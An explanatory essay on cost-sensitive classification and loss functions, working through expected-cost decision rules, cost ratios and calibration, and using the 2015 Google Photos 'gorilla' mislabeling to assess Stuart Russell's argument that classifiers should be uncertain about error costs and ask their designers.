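# Asking designers which errors are worse, as a way to learn a loss function

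## How a classifier uses the costs of its errors

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photo, an email or a loan application, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Some wrong labels do much more harm than others. A loss function assigns each possible error a number for how bad it is. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that designers cannot specify all of these numbers in advance. He proposed that the system should be uncertain about them, sometimes ask its designer which of two errors is worse, and sometimes decline to give a label. His proposal builds on older theory about how to choose a label when the numbers are given.

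### From probabilities to a label

Most classifiers are trained on a large set of inputs that people have labeled. A training procedure adjusts the program until its output fits those labels. Many classifiers also estimate how probable each label is for a given input, as Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*. This estimate is the posterior probability, which the system gives a label after seeing the input. The prior probability is the one it would give before seeing the input. The users of a photo application presumably photograph people far more often than gorillas, so the prior probability of "person" is high. The pixels of a particular photo may still lead the system to a posterior probability of 0.9 for gorilla and 0.1 for person.

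Those two numbers describe what the photo probably shows, but they don't settle which label the application should print under it. A doctor who gives a patient a 10% chance of meningitis doesn't send the patient home, because missing the disease would be much worse than running an unnecessary test. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, makes the same point about credit cards, where a bank can be right to refuse a large transaction that is probably legitimate. He treats assigning a label as acting as if that label were true, so the choice of label should depend on the consequences of that action as well as on the probabilities.

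So the system also needs a loss function. For a classifier, this can be a table called the cost matrix, with one cost for each pair of true label and assigned label. The costs can represent money, wasted time, the severity of an illness or an insult to the person in the photo, as long as they all use the same scale.

The system never knows the true label when it has to act, so it cannot simply look up the cost of what it is about to do. It can work out an average. Write C(i, j) for the cost of assigning label i when the true label is j, and P(j | x) for the posterior probability of label j given the input x. The expected cost of assigning label i is the average cost of that decision, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

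expected cost of i = Σⱼ C(i, j) × P(j | x)

The sum is over every label that might be the true one. The classifier computes this sum for each label i and chooses the label whose expected cost is lowest.

The simplest cost matrix has 0 for every correct label and 1 for every error. This is uniform loss, which counts every error as equally bad. Under it, the expected cost of a label is the probability that the label is wrong, which is 1 minus its posterior probability, so the rule picks the most probable label. A designer who never thinks about costs and lets the system output the most probable label has in effect chosen uniform loss. This is often the default in software. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page in the manual of the widely used software library scikit-learn, gives a posterior probability of 0.5 as the default cut-off between two labels and warns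 that this default is "most likely not optimal for the task at hand".

### The photo, worked through

Take the photo with posterior probability 0.9 for gorilla and 0.1 for person. Let calling a gorilla a person cost 1, and let calling a person a gorilla (an error that Google's photo application made in 2015) cost r. The cost matrix is then:

| | True label: gorilla | True label: person |
|---|---|---|
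| Assigned label: gorilla | 0 | r |
| Assigned label: person | 1 | 0 |

If the system assigns "gorilla", it is wrong with probability 0.1 and that error has a cost of r, so the expected cost is 0.1 × r. If it assigns "person", it is wrong with probability 0.9 and that error has a cost of 1, so the expected cost is 0.9.

Under uniform loss, r is 1, so the expected cost is 0.1 for the label "gorilla" and 0.9 for "person", and the classifier chooses "gorilla". The expected cost of "gorilla" rises in proportion to r and equals that of "person" at r = 9. Above 9, the classifier chooses "person", even though it still assigns a probability of 0.9 to the photo showing a gorilla. If the designer considers the insult a hundred times as bad as the harmless mistake, the expected costs are 10 for "gorilla" and 0.9 for "person".

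For fixed costs, the system should print "gorilla" only when the posterior probability of that label is at least r / (1 + r). This threshold is 0.5 when the errors are equally bad, 0.9 when r is 9, and about 0.99 when r is 100.

### Why only the ratio matters

With two labels, the table has four entries, but the decision depends on a single number, the cost ratio, which is how many times worse one error is than the other. Multiplying every cost in the table by the same positive number, say 50, makes both expected costs 50 times as large, so the lower one stays lower. Elkan describes this as a change in the unit of account, like moving from dollars to cents. Adding the same constant to all four entries raises both expected costs by that constant, because the probabilities sum to 1, so their order again stays the same.

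Adding a constant to every cost can mislead someone who compares only the costs of the two errors. Suppose the errors cost 10 and 1, and the designer adds 5 to everything. The errors now cost 15 and 6, and the correct labels cost 5 each. Someone who divides 15 by 6 gets 2.5 and wrongly concludes that the classifier should label the photo "gorilla". They should instead compare how much more each error costs than the correct label for the same photo, which is still 10 against 1. Dividing one error cost by the other gives the right ratio only when correct labels cost nothing.

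*Cost-sensitive Multi-class Classification from Probability Estimates* (O'Brien, Gupta and Gray, 2008) proves that one may add a different constant to each column, that is, to all the costs that share a true label, without changing any decision. The system's choice of label can't alter what the photo really shows, so the added cost is the same whichever label it prints. A designer can therefore always set the cost of a correct label to 0, however many labels there are. With two labels, this leaves two error costs, which rescaling reduces to one ratio.

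This result also clarifies a case that Elkan presents as a mistake. A public dataset on German bank customers comes with a cost matrix in which lending to a customer who defaults costs 5, refusing a customer who would have repaid costs 1, and the two correct decisions cost 0. Elkan objects that a refused loan moves no money, so both kinds of refusal must have the same cost. The 1 is a profit the bank never made, he argues, and shouldn't be combined with a loss of principal measured from a different baseline. He is right about the accounting, since the bank's totals come out correctly with refusals at 0, a default at 5 and a repaid loan at −1 (a gain). But adding 1 to both entries for the customers who repay gives the original matrix, so by the column property the two versions lead to the same decision on every applicant. The faulty baseline matters only when someone compares totals across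 different groups of applicants, as Elkan does in his illustration.

Elkan requires that an error cost more than the correct label would have. Suppose the table instead gave a lower cost to calling a gorilla a person than to calling it a gorilla, while "person" remained the lower-cost label for people. The best policy would then be to label every photo "person" without looking at it. The unit of cost is arbitrary only while the two errors are compared just with each other. If the system also has to weigh a wrong label against a minute of its designer's time, it needs the costs of the errors and the minute on one scale, and the ratio between the two errors is no longer enough.

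### The probabilities have to be right as well

The rule multiplies costs by probabilities, so inaccurate probabilities can lead to bad decisions even when the cost matrix is good. Uniform loss mostly hides this problem. O'Brien and colleagues constructed a case with three labels in which the classifier received the same piece of evidence twice and treated the copies as independent, which pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1. In their example, this distortion caused no wrong labels under uniform loss, because the most probable label stayed the same, but it caused many under unequal costs. They found the same pattern in a classifier with the opposite fault, which pulled its probabilities towards the overall frequency of each label.

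Suppose the system reports a 0.99 probability of "gorilla" for a kind of photo that shows a gorilla only nine times out of ten. If the designer's cost ratio is 50, the system should print "person", because 50 is well above the true odds of 9 to 1. Instead it compares 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 with 0.99 and prints "gorilla". The label is wrong even though the designer's answer about costs was fine. A large cost ratio moves the decision threshold close to the end of the probability scale, where the difference between 0.9 and 0.99 matters a great deal, but probably few people would notice it from the labels alone.

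### Costs that depend on the input

So far we have assumed that each kind of error has one fixed cost. Herde and colleagues distinguish three cases. Uniform costs are the same for every error. Class-dependent costs, which they think are probably the most common in work on unequal costs, depend only on the true and assigned labels, so a cost matrix can specify them fully. Instance-dependent costs also depend on the particular input. The paper's example is a classifier that grades local electricity grids by how much solar power they can take. The same grading error is worse when more households depend on the grid.

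In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a legitimate transaction earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 purchase when the probability of fraud is above roughly 15%. For a $1,000 purchase, the cut-off falls to just under 4%. If each purchase has a 10% chance of fraud, the bank should approve the $100 one and refuse the $1,000 one, and no single cost ratio will produce both decisions.

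Splitting the labels can sometimes restore a fixed table. Turney, in *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning*, suggests replacing "sick" with "sick and young" and "sick and elderly" when diagnostic errors are more serious in elderly patients. He calls this an imperfect solution when the cost varies continuously, as it does with the size of a fraud. It also makes the table longer. In some of his other cases, the cost depends on circumstances outside the input. For example, an alarm that comes too late for anyone to respond is useless, however accurate, and a second alarm about the same fault is worth less than the first.

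In the photo application, an offensive label plausibly does less harm in a private album than on a public page. A designer who says how bad the error is "in general" has either averaged over such differences or pictured one typical case. When the differences are large, the system has to estimate the cost of each error for each new input, as it does the probabilities. Elkan's 2001 newsletter post, *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, points readers to his work with Bianca Zadrozny on this situation, in which both the costs and the probabilities are unknown.

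### Where the notion of loss comes from

Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, credits this idea to Laplace and Gauss. Fisher had complained that a "cost function for faulty judgments" suited the inspection of factory goods but did not belong in ordinary research. Neyman replied by quoting Gauss, who compared measuring a quantity to a game of chance in which one can only lose. Each error is a loss, and the risk of the game is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. This sum is the expected cost of the decision rule above. Gauss added that the loss to attach to a given error is not self-evident and is partly a matter of choice. He used the square of the error because it was the simplest suitable function. Laplace had used the absolute size of the error, which Gauss considered no less arbitrary.

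The term "loss function" comes from statistical decision theory, the study of how to act well on uncertain data. Campolo (2025), in *Loss*, a history of the concept, finds the word "loss" in its statistical sense in a 1939 paper by Abraham Wald, who observed that in industrial production the importance of an error can often be expressed in money. Wald called the function a "weight function". Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick called it the loss function in 1949, according to MacTutor's *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (L)*. Machine learning engineers later adopted the term and now use it mostly for the quantity that training minimizes. Whether the costs of errors belong in that quantity or only in the final choice of a label is a separate question.

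Gauss and Laplace could use one short formula to give the loss for every possible error, because an error in measurement has a size. Some labels allow this too. The grid grades run from 1 to 5, and Herde and colleagues suggest basing the loss on how many grades off the label is. But a photo application's labels, such as "gorilla" and "person", have no such distance between them, so somebody has to decide what each entry in the table should be.

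Machine learning was slow to deal with unequal error costs. Turney cites work on fixed but unequal costs from 1974 and 1984, but he judged that most of the field's literature ignored all costs, unless accuracy counts as a cost measure. By 2001, unequal costs were a recognised research topic, though Elkan wrote that year that work on costs that vary with the input was only just beginning. Most of this research assumed the costs were already known. Herde and colleagues list ten groups of methods that take unequal error costs into account when choosing which examples a person should label. In nine of them, someone has to specify the costs beforehand, and only one is designed to learn them by asking.

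## Russell's argument from the Google Photos error

Russell illustrates his proposal with an error that Google Photos made in 2015. The app, which Google had released that May, recognizes what a user's pictures show and groups them under headings. On 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a web developer in Brooklyn, found pictures of himself and a friend, both of whom are Black, under the heading "Gorillas". He posted a screenshot on Twitter. Its other headings, such as "airplanes", "skyscrapers" and "bikes", seemed to fit their pictures, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. In WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), Alciné explains that people have historically used the word to describe Black people, and that of all the derogatory terms the app could have produced, it produced that one.

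### What Google did about it

Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, answered Alciné about two hours later and asked permission to examine the data in his account. International Business Times' *Google racist blunder* reports that Zunger called the error "100% not OK". WNYC reports that Google resolved the complaint within 14 hours. The company told CBS News that it was "appalled and genuinely sorry".

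Google's immediate fix was to stop applying the label "gorilla" to groups of photos. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) quotes Zunger announcing longer-term fixes to both language ("words to be careful about in photos of people") and image recognition, especially of dark-skinned faces. In the decision rule, a list of risky words changes the losses assigned to errors, and better recognition changes the probabilities. Zunger also said that Google had labeled people of all races as dogs, according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015).

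Two and a half years later, the immediate fix was still in place. The Star's *Google fixed ‘racist algorithm’ by blocking gorillas from image recognition* (2018) was one of several news reports on this in January 2018. Russell's source is Tom Simonite's *Wired* article of 11 January 2018. The news site The Markup later wrote that Google had "only patched over the problem".

The New York Times tested the app again in May 2023 with 44 images of people, animals and objects. PetaPixel reports that the app found the cats and the kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the pictures showed primates. Apple's photo app also failed to find the primates, though a search for "gorilla" did return a picture of a roll of Gorilla Tape, where the word itself was visible. A Google spokesman said the company had decided that the benefit of such labels "does not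 outweigh the risk of harm".

That test may no longer describe the app. Google has since added Ask Photos, a search feature that uses its Gemini models to answer complex queries, and *6 new things you can do with AI in Google Photos* (Marzan, 2025) announced in November 2025 that more users would get it. The Museum of Failure's undated exhibit page, *Google PHOTOS*, says the block is still in place "nearly a decade later", but this is weak evidence about the newer search.

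### The argument in six premises

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, discusses the case on pages 59 to 61. The passage is part of his criticism of what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. His argument can be set out as six premises:

1. A system that only perceives needs accurate probabilities. Posting a label is an action with consequences, so unless the system never makes mistakes, its designer must also supply the cost of each error (pages 59–60).
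2. Google's algorithm almost certainly minimized a fixed loss function that counted every error as equally bad (page 60).
3. The true costs are unequal. Calling a person a gorilla is far worse than confusing two breeds of terrier (page 60).
4. Thousands of possible labels give millions of possible costs, and Google would have found it very difficult to specify them all in advance (page 60).
5. The system should therefore be uncertain about the costs, and its way of learning and classifying should take that uncertainty into account (page 60).
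6. Such a system might sometimes ask its designer which of two errors is worse, and might refuse to label some images (page 60).

Some of Russell's premises are weaker than others. He infers the claim about Google's loss function from ordinary practice. The step from "too many costs to write down" to "be uncertain about them" also leaves out some alternatives, including the one Google chose.

### When a label becomes an action

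Russell's example of pure perception is a program that reports a 70% probability that a dog is a Norfolk terrier and a 30% probability that it is a Norwich terrier. These are two categories in ImageNet, a large database of labeled images, and an endnote on page 304 adds that breeders' classifications treated them as one breed until 1964. The program passes its two numbers to the rest of the system, which decides what to do. Russell calls the objective of a purely perceptual program unproblematic, because even a safe superintelligent machine would need its perception to be as accurate and well calibrated as possible. (A well-calibrated system is one whose 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time.)

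Losses arise when a program acts on the numbers. Russell has in mind a program that posts labels on a website or a social media account. Alciné's case suggests that a label can do harm before it is posted publicly. As far as the reports show, the heading appeared in his own library and became public because he published it, so it was already insulting when only he could see it. Showing search results is also an action. When someone searches for "gorilla", the app chooses which pictures to show, and leaving out a picture of a gorilla is a loss to the person who wanted to find it.

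This makes the first premise hard to dispute for a product like Google Photos, where almost everything the app shows a user depends on a decision. The premise is more useful for dividing one system into a part that estimates probabilities and a part that acts on them than for sorting systems into harmless and harmful ones. The part that estimates probabilities can still do harm. If its estimates are badly wrong for some people, the part that acts may insult them even with a sensible cost matrix.

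Whether a designer can really keep costs out of the perceptual part depends on what the training loss does, which is a separate dispute.

### Did Google count every error as equally bad?

The second premise is that Google's loss function was fixed and that it weighted every error equally. The first claim is very likely, since a designer normally chooses the training objective before training begins. Russell supports the second by saying that systems which learn from labeled examples usually aim for the highest predictive accuracy, which counts all mistakes equally. He considers both claims "almost certain", but he also says it is unclear exactly how the error occurred. His endnote for the incident cites a Yahoo Tech news story from the following day.

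Zunger's announcement gives this inference some support. He said Google was still working on a list of words to be careful about in photos of people. If the app had already treated some labels as riskier when a person might be in the picture, he would probably have talked about fixing that safeguard. His remark about dogs is also consistent with the inference, because an app that assigned a high loss to labeling a person as any kind of animal should rarely have made that error. He gave no figures, however.

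However, many programs show a label only when its probability is above some cut-off, and Google's may have done so. Using a cut-off means the designer has already treated a wrong label as worse than no label. The loss function would then be less simple than the one Russell describes, even if it treated all wrong labels as equally bad. He may well be right about Google, but his evidence is about the field's habits.

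### The training-data explanation

The main rival explanation is that Google's probabilities were wrong because its training photos didn't represent people properly. Suppose a training set contains many photos of light-skinned people labeled "person" and few of dark-skinned people. Training fits the program's output to the labels across the whole set. Mistakes on a small group add little to the total error, so the program can do very well overall while learning little about how that group looks. When it receives a photo of a dark-skinned person, it may give "person" too low a probability and some animal too high a one. If it then picks the most probable label, it will get it wrong.

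PetaPixel reports that Google gave this explanation, claiming that its training data had not included enough photos of Black people. The report is not strong evidence, because it is second-hand, came eight years after the event, and includes neither Google's own words nor a count of the photos. Zunger's plan to improve recognition of dark-skinned faces also suggests this explanation. Alciné seems to have suspected something similar immediately, since he asked Google on Twitter what kind of sample images it had used.

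A Google spokesperson later acknowledged that even an accurate model may learn or amplify biases in its data. The statement, reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, responded to a different case of biased image labeling and doesn't tell us what was in the 2015 training set.

A shortage of photos of Black people would not by itself explain why the app also labeled people of other races as dogs. The program may have been generally bad at telling people from animals, and worse at it for people with dark skin. Error rates for each group would show whether this was so, but Zunger's remark doesn't include any.

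### How much the costs could have changed

Both explanations can be true, because the decision rule uses both the losses assigned to errors and the probabilities. The more confident the system was in "gorilla", the more unequal the losses had to be to change the label. As before, r is how many times worse it is to call a person a gorilla than to call a gorilla a person. The system prints "person" only if r exceeds the probability of "gorilla" divided by the probability of "person". If the system gave "gorilla" a posterior probability of 0.9999 for one of Alciné's photos, r had to exceed 9,999 for it to print "person".

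| Posterior probability of "gorilla" | Cost ratio above which the system prints "person" |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 999 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 |

A designer who had entered a cost ratio of 100 would have prevented the error at any of the first three probabilities, but not at 0.999. We don't know which row Alciné's photos belong to. At 0.6, Russell's explanation looks good, because almost any designer who considered the question would have chosen a ratio above 1.5. At 0.9999, the training data look like the main problem. A designer might still say that the insult is ten thousand times as bad as the harmless mistake, but it would be odd to blame the failure mainly on not entering that number when the program put the probability that a man was a gorilla so close to 1.

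Alciné complained about a set of pictures, all showing the same two people at the same concert. Whatever misled the program in one picture could easily have misled it in the others, so we can infer less from the repeated error than it may seem.

The two remedies also have different side effects. Better training data would have raised the probability of "person" for these photos and could have left the labels on gorilla photos unchanged. A high cost ratio protects people by raising the probability required for the label "gorilla". With a ratio of 100, the system labels a photo "person" whenever the probability of "gorilla" is below 0.99, and many of those photos do show gorillas. Users would then find some gorilla pictures under "person", which is an error, though only a minor nuisance.

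Good calibration on average wouldn't remove the problem either. If a system reports a 0.99 probability of "gorilla" for each of 10,000 photos, and 9,900 of them show gorillas and 100 show people, it is perfectly calibrated on those photos. But all 100 people might be Black. Every expected loss would then be right for the collection as a whole, while one group of users received all the insults. The accuracy and calibration that Russell asks of a perceptual system would have to hold for each group of people separately to protect anyone in Alciné's position.

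Russell's recommendation does not depend on how this dispute ends. His example does need uniform loss to explain the incident, which he introduces with "that's how Google had an unfortunate problem". If the training data were entirely to blame, the example would be weaker, because it would mostly illustrate bad probabilities. But some errors could still be worse than others, and how much worse could still be hard to specify.

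### Unequal costs, and too many of them

Few people would deny that the true costs are unequal. Russell points to the public relations disaster as proof that uniform loss was not the true loss function of Google or its users. The contrast with the dog labels is at least as strong evidence. By Zunger's account, the app had also labeled people of all races as dogs, but the gorilla label led to an apology and a block that lasted for years.

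The cost of an error also depends on who is in the photo. Because of the history that Alciné describes, "gorilla" is a racial insult when applied to a Black person, but on a photo of a white person it would probably be embarrassing or funny. A cost matrix with one column for "person" gives both mistakes the same cost. Turney's suggestion of splitting a label would help in principle, but the app would have to classify its users by race, which has obvious problems.

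The number of possible errors is a weaker point than it first appears, because designers can set the losses with a few rules. A thousand labels give 999,000 ordered pairs of different labels, too many to set one by one, but a rule such as "calling a person any kind of animal has a loss of 1,000, and every other error has a loss of 1" covers them all with two numbers. Zunger's list of words to be careful about would have worked in much the same way. The losses are too many to specify only if they vary in ways that a few rules can't capture.

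One example suggests that they do vary like that. WNYC mentions that Flickr, another photo service, had labeled concentration camps as "jungle gyms". A designer who had thought carefully about people and animals could easily have missed this pair, because neither label looks offensive by itself and the harm depends on knowing what happened there. It is hard to foresee which entries need a high number, and the size of the table makes it harder, because the few terrible errors are scattered among a great many harmless ones.

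WNYC also interviewed the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio about the incident. He thought people would have to tell the machine why it makes specific mistakes, and that it would need "thousands or millions of examples" to catch all the different types of error. This supports Russell's view that the designer can't settle everything in advance. But if Bengio is right, Russell's remedy could require people to supply as many corrections while the system is running as there were losses they couldn't write down beforehand.

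### Does it follow that the system should be uncertain?

Russell concludes that the system should be uncertain about the costs because a designer can't specify them all. Google took another option when it identified one intolerable error and blocked the label that caused it. This seems to have prevented the error from recurring, and it didn't require assigning probabilities to possible costs or asking any questions.

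Suppose a missing label on a real gorilla photo has a loss of 1 and the insult has a loss of r. Withholding the label from a photo is then the better choice when r exceeds the probability of "gorilla" divided by the probability that the photo shows a person. The block withholds the label from every photo, even a perfect portrait of a gorilla. If the program sometimes reports a probability of 0.9999 for "gorilla" and Google trusts that figure, the block makes sense only if the insult is at least 9,999 times as bad as the missing label. Google may have thought it was, or it may have thought that a report of 0.9999 from this program meant little when people had dark skin. The spokesman's remark in 2023 that the benefit did not outweigh the risk of harm is consistent with both explanations. Neither requires Google to have been unsure how bad the insult was, and by then it knew that fairly well.

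Another, more technical objection is that uncertainty about r doesn't change which labels the system prints, as long as the photos themselves carry no information about the losses. Only the average of r affects the expected loss. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to r being 1 or 99, so its average is 50. For a photo with a 0.9 probability of "gorilla", the expected loss from printing "gorilla" is 0.1 × 50 = 5, and the expected loss from printing "person" is 0.9, so the system prints "person". A system with r fixed at 50 would print the same label. A designer could therefore put in a best guess for each loss and get the same labels without any uncertainty in the system.

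Russell (2022) accepts this point about averages in general terms in *If We Succeed*. He argues for uncertainty about objectives with the example of medical treatment, where the preferences of patients, families and doctors aren't known at the start. He writes that uncertainty can be averaged away if nothing can resolve it, leaving an equivalent problem with a definite objective. This no longer works when the machine can get more evidence about what people want. In the photo example, a designer's answer might reveal that r is 1. The system should then print "gorilla", which a system with r fixed at 50 would never do for that photo.

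So the argument needs another premise between the fourth and the fifth: that the system can learn more about how bad each error is while it is in use, and that doing so is worthwhile. In his 2022 essay, Russell makes this the main difference between his approach and the standard model. He mentions many sources of such evidence, including people's choices, commands, requests and inaction. Alciné's complaint would presumably count too, though it came after the app had made the mistake. The extra premise is plausible for a photo app whose designers are easy to reach. It would fail for a device that has to work for years without contact with anyone, and the designer would then have to rely on a careful best guess.

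### Asking, refusing and blocking

Russell imagines a question that compares mistaking a dog for a cat with "misclassifying a person as an animal". If Google's system had asked a designer this before the launch, the designer would almost certainly have called the second error worse. The answer would also have covered a large part of the table at once, because "animal" stands for hundreds of labels. But the system wouldn't have learned how much worse the error was, and at a posterior probability of 0.9999 it would still have chosen the same label unless it knew that the ratio of the two losses was enormous. Someone also has to make the system pick this question from the vast number it could ask. Russell's proposal spares the designer from having to foresee the terrible errors only if the algorithm is reasonably good at finding them.

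Russell suggests that an uncertain algorithm might refuse to label some images, then immediately reports that Google Photos does refuse to classify gorillas. Shown a very clear picture of a gorilla with two babies, it answered that it was "not seeing this clearly yet" (page 60). This refusal is closer to the opposite of his proposal than to an example of it. His algorithm would decline to label particular images because it is uncertain how bad a mistake would be, whereas people at Google decided once, for all images, that a certain label was too dangerous to use. If its probabilities were trustworthy, Russell's algorithm would have good reason to label the gorilla with two babies, since the chance of insulting anyone with that picture is close to zero.

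Blocking the label worked for gorillas because few people need to search for them. It would work poorly for dogs, the label that Zunger said had been wrongly applied to people of all races. Google used "dog" as a heading when promoting the app and as an example of a simple search. A large share of users want to search for dogs, so the company had to get the probabilities right, set the loss for each error more carefully, or accept some errors. Even for primates, the block seems to have extended well beyond the label that caused the trouble. In the 2023 test, people couldn't find their pictures of baboons or orangutans either.

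Its other weakness is that it came after the harm. Google learned how serious this error was from Alciné, in public. Russell writes that adopting the standard model was not a poor choice at the time and that many of the resulting systems are very useful. But he objects on page 61 that people can't go on correcting the major errors in an objective by trial and error as machines become more intelligent and their effects more global.

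## How many costs there are and how many questions they need

With k labels, a photo that belongs under one of them can wrongly receive any of the other k − 1. The cost matrix therefore has k(k − 1) entries for errors, counting each pair of labels once in each direction. For example, 1,000 labels give the 999,000 pairs already mentioned, and 2,000 labels give 3,998,000, in line with Russell's "millions".

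Some classifiers have many more labels than that. Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010), in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, trained classifiers on 10,184 categories from ImageNet, which gives about 104 million pairs. (A few of these aren't really errors, since some of the categories contain others.)

### Why a full ranking takes millions of answers

A system that knows nothing about the costs and can only ask its designer which of two errors is worse may need three questions to rank three errors. There are six possible rankings, and each answer eliminates the ones that contradict it. Whatever the system asks, one of the two possible answers leaves at least half of the remaining rankings. In the worst case, six rankings become three and then two, so the system needs a third question.

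A set of n errors has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible rankings. A series of q answers can distinguish at most 2^q rankings, so in the worst case the system needs at least log₂(n!) answers. For large n, this is roughly n × (log₂ n − 1.44). For 999,000 errors, it is about 18.5 million questions. A designer who spent five seconds on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 13 years.

| Labels | Possible errors | Fewest questions for a full ranking | Time at five seconds each |
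|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 459 | 38 minutes |
| 50 | 2,450 | 24,000 | 33 hours |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 18.5 million | 13 working years |
| 2,000 | 3,998,000 | 82 million | 57 working years |
| 10,184 | 104 million | 2.6 billion | 1,800 working years |

No choice of questions can beat this bound if every ranking is possible at the start. Merge sort, a standard sorting procedure, comes close to it, needing at most about 18.9 million questions for 999,000 errors.

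The system probably doesn't need a full ranking, though. Nobody cares about the exact order of half a million harmless mistakes. The designer could sort the errors into five levels of severity by comparing each one with a few reference errors, which takes at most three questions per error. That is still 3 million questions and about two working years. Even a single question about each error, such as whether it is worse than calling a dog a cat, would take eight months. (A ranking is also less than the system needs, since it contains no cost ratios, and getting those takes other kinds of question.)

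Skipping the errors that the classifier almost never makes also reduces the number of questions. Deng and colleagues found that only a few of the wrong labels for a given image cause real confusion. A classifier may well confuse a German shepherd with a husky, but rarely with a dishrag. If each of 1,000 labels had ten plausible wrong alternatives, there would be 10,000 errors to rank. Ranking them would take at least 118,000 questions, or about four working weeks.

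But the system would have to learn which errors are plausible from a set of test photos. If those photos included few dark-skinned people, the gorilla error might not have appeared on the list. Leaving out rare errors is safe only if the system can estimate well which errors are rare, and in the Google case a poor estimate may have been part of the problem.

### Asking about groups of labels

Asking about whole groups of labels, as in Russell's sample question about misclassifying a person as an animal, avoids most of this work. If the designer divides the 1,000 labels into ten groups, there are only 90 costs for errors between groups, and ranking them takes about 460 questions. Each group also needs a cost for errors inside it, such as confusing two breeds of dog, which brings the total to 100 costs and at least 525 questions. A designer could answer these in about 45 minutes.

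One number now stands for every error between two groups, even if some of those errors are much worse than others. Labeling a person "butterfly" is silly, and labeling a Black person "gorilla" is a racial insult, but both count as "person as animal". A designer who pictures a typical member of the group might say that such errors are 20 times as bad as labeling an animal as a person. A ratio of 20 is too low to change the label when the posterior probability of "gorilla" is 0.99, so the insult would still appear.

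The designer could instead choose 1,000, with the worst member in mind. If a photo might show a person, the system can then label it "dog" only when it gives "dog" a probability of at least 99.9%. This prevents the insult, but the system would label many ordinary pictures of dogs "person".

So the errors between any two groups have to be about equally bad. Choosing such groups requires knowing roughly how bad each error is, which is what the designer was being asked in the first place. It helps to ask more questions about some true labels than others. When the true label is "person", there are only 999 possible errors, and finding the worst takes 998 questions, or 83 minutes. Ranking all of them takes at least 8,500 questions, or about 12 hours. For a photo application this seems a very good use of the designer's time, and it would almost certainly have identified "gorilla" as one of the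 worst errors.

It wouldn't have revealed Flickr's "jungle gym" label for concentration camps, because no person needs to be in the picture. Camps and climbing frames would probably both belong to a group such as "structures", so this error would have the same cost as confusing a barn with a shed, and the designer would never see a question about it.

### Reading costs off a taxonomy

Researchers in image recognition have mostly taken costs from a tree of categories, which requires no questions. *A hierarchical loss and its problems when classifying non-hierarchically*, by Wu, Tygert and LeCun, gives the example that confusing a sheepdog with a skyscraper should cost more than confusing it with a poodle, since poodles are dogs too.

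Deng and colleagues took their tree from WordNet, a database of English that arranges nouns by what kind of thing they name. The cost of an error is the height of the lowest point in the tree that lies above both the true label and the assigned label. Height is the length of the longest path from that point down to a single category. In their example, labeling a sailboat as any kind of aircraft costs 6, while labeling it as a galleon costs less because both are vessels. As usual, the classifier picks the label with the lowest expected cost.

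With this rule, all four classifiers tested had a lower average cost than when every error counted equally. For a photo of a whipsnake, the ordinary classifier chose the label "sundial", an error with a cost of 16, while the version using the tree chose "ribbon snake", with a cost of 3. The second label is also wrong, but it tells a user that the picture shows a snake. This mattered a lot in 2010, when the best accuracy on the full set of categories was only 6.4%.

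The method depends on how well the tree reflects which errors matter. Deng and colleagues admit that "food tuna" and "fish tuna" are far apart in WordNet, because one is under food and the other under fish. The method therefore heavily penalizes an error that few people would notice.

For people and gorillas, the tree has the opposite fault. On the usual scale of species, genus, family, order, class, phylum and kingdom, a person and a gorilla meet at the family of great apes, two steps up. A person and a dog meet at the class of mammals, four steps up, and a person and a butterfly meet at the animal kingdom, six steps up. If the cost of mislabeling a person comes from this tree, "gorilla" is the mildest of the three mistakes and "butterfly" is the worst.

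The problem goes beyond this one pair. Deng and colleagues found that their classifiers confused categories more often when the categories were close together in the WordNet tree, and the relation was surprisingly strong. Tree distance therefore largely measures how alike things are. People often care about likeness, but the claim of likeness was part of the insult in the Google case.

A taxonomy can rank errors wrongly even in an example that researchers use to argue for it. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car, for which mistaking a person for a tree is much worse than mistaking a lamppost for a tree. But a taxonomy organized by kind ranks the lamppost error as more serious, because people and trees are both living things and a lamppost is an artifact.

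### Why no tree would have changed the label

Redrawing the tree so that people are far from every animal would raise the cost of calling a person a gorilla and the cost of calling a gorilla a person by the same amount, because the distance between two labels is the same in both directions. Their ratio is therefore always 1, and the system still prints "gorilla" when the posterior probability of that label is 0.9.

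Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) prove more generally, in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, that if one label has a posterior probability above 0.5, no cost based on height in a tree can make the system choose a different label, whatever the shape of the tree. Suppose the most probable label is i, and the system switches to j, at distance h. If i is the true label, switching raises the cost by h. If some other label is true, switching lowers the cost by at most h, because j can be at most h closer to the true label than i is. Since i is true more than half the time, switching raises the cost on average.

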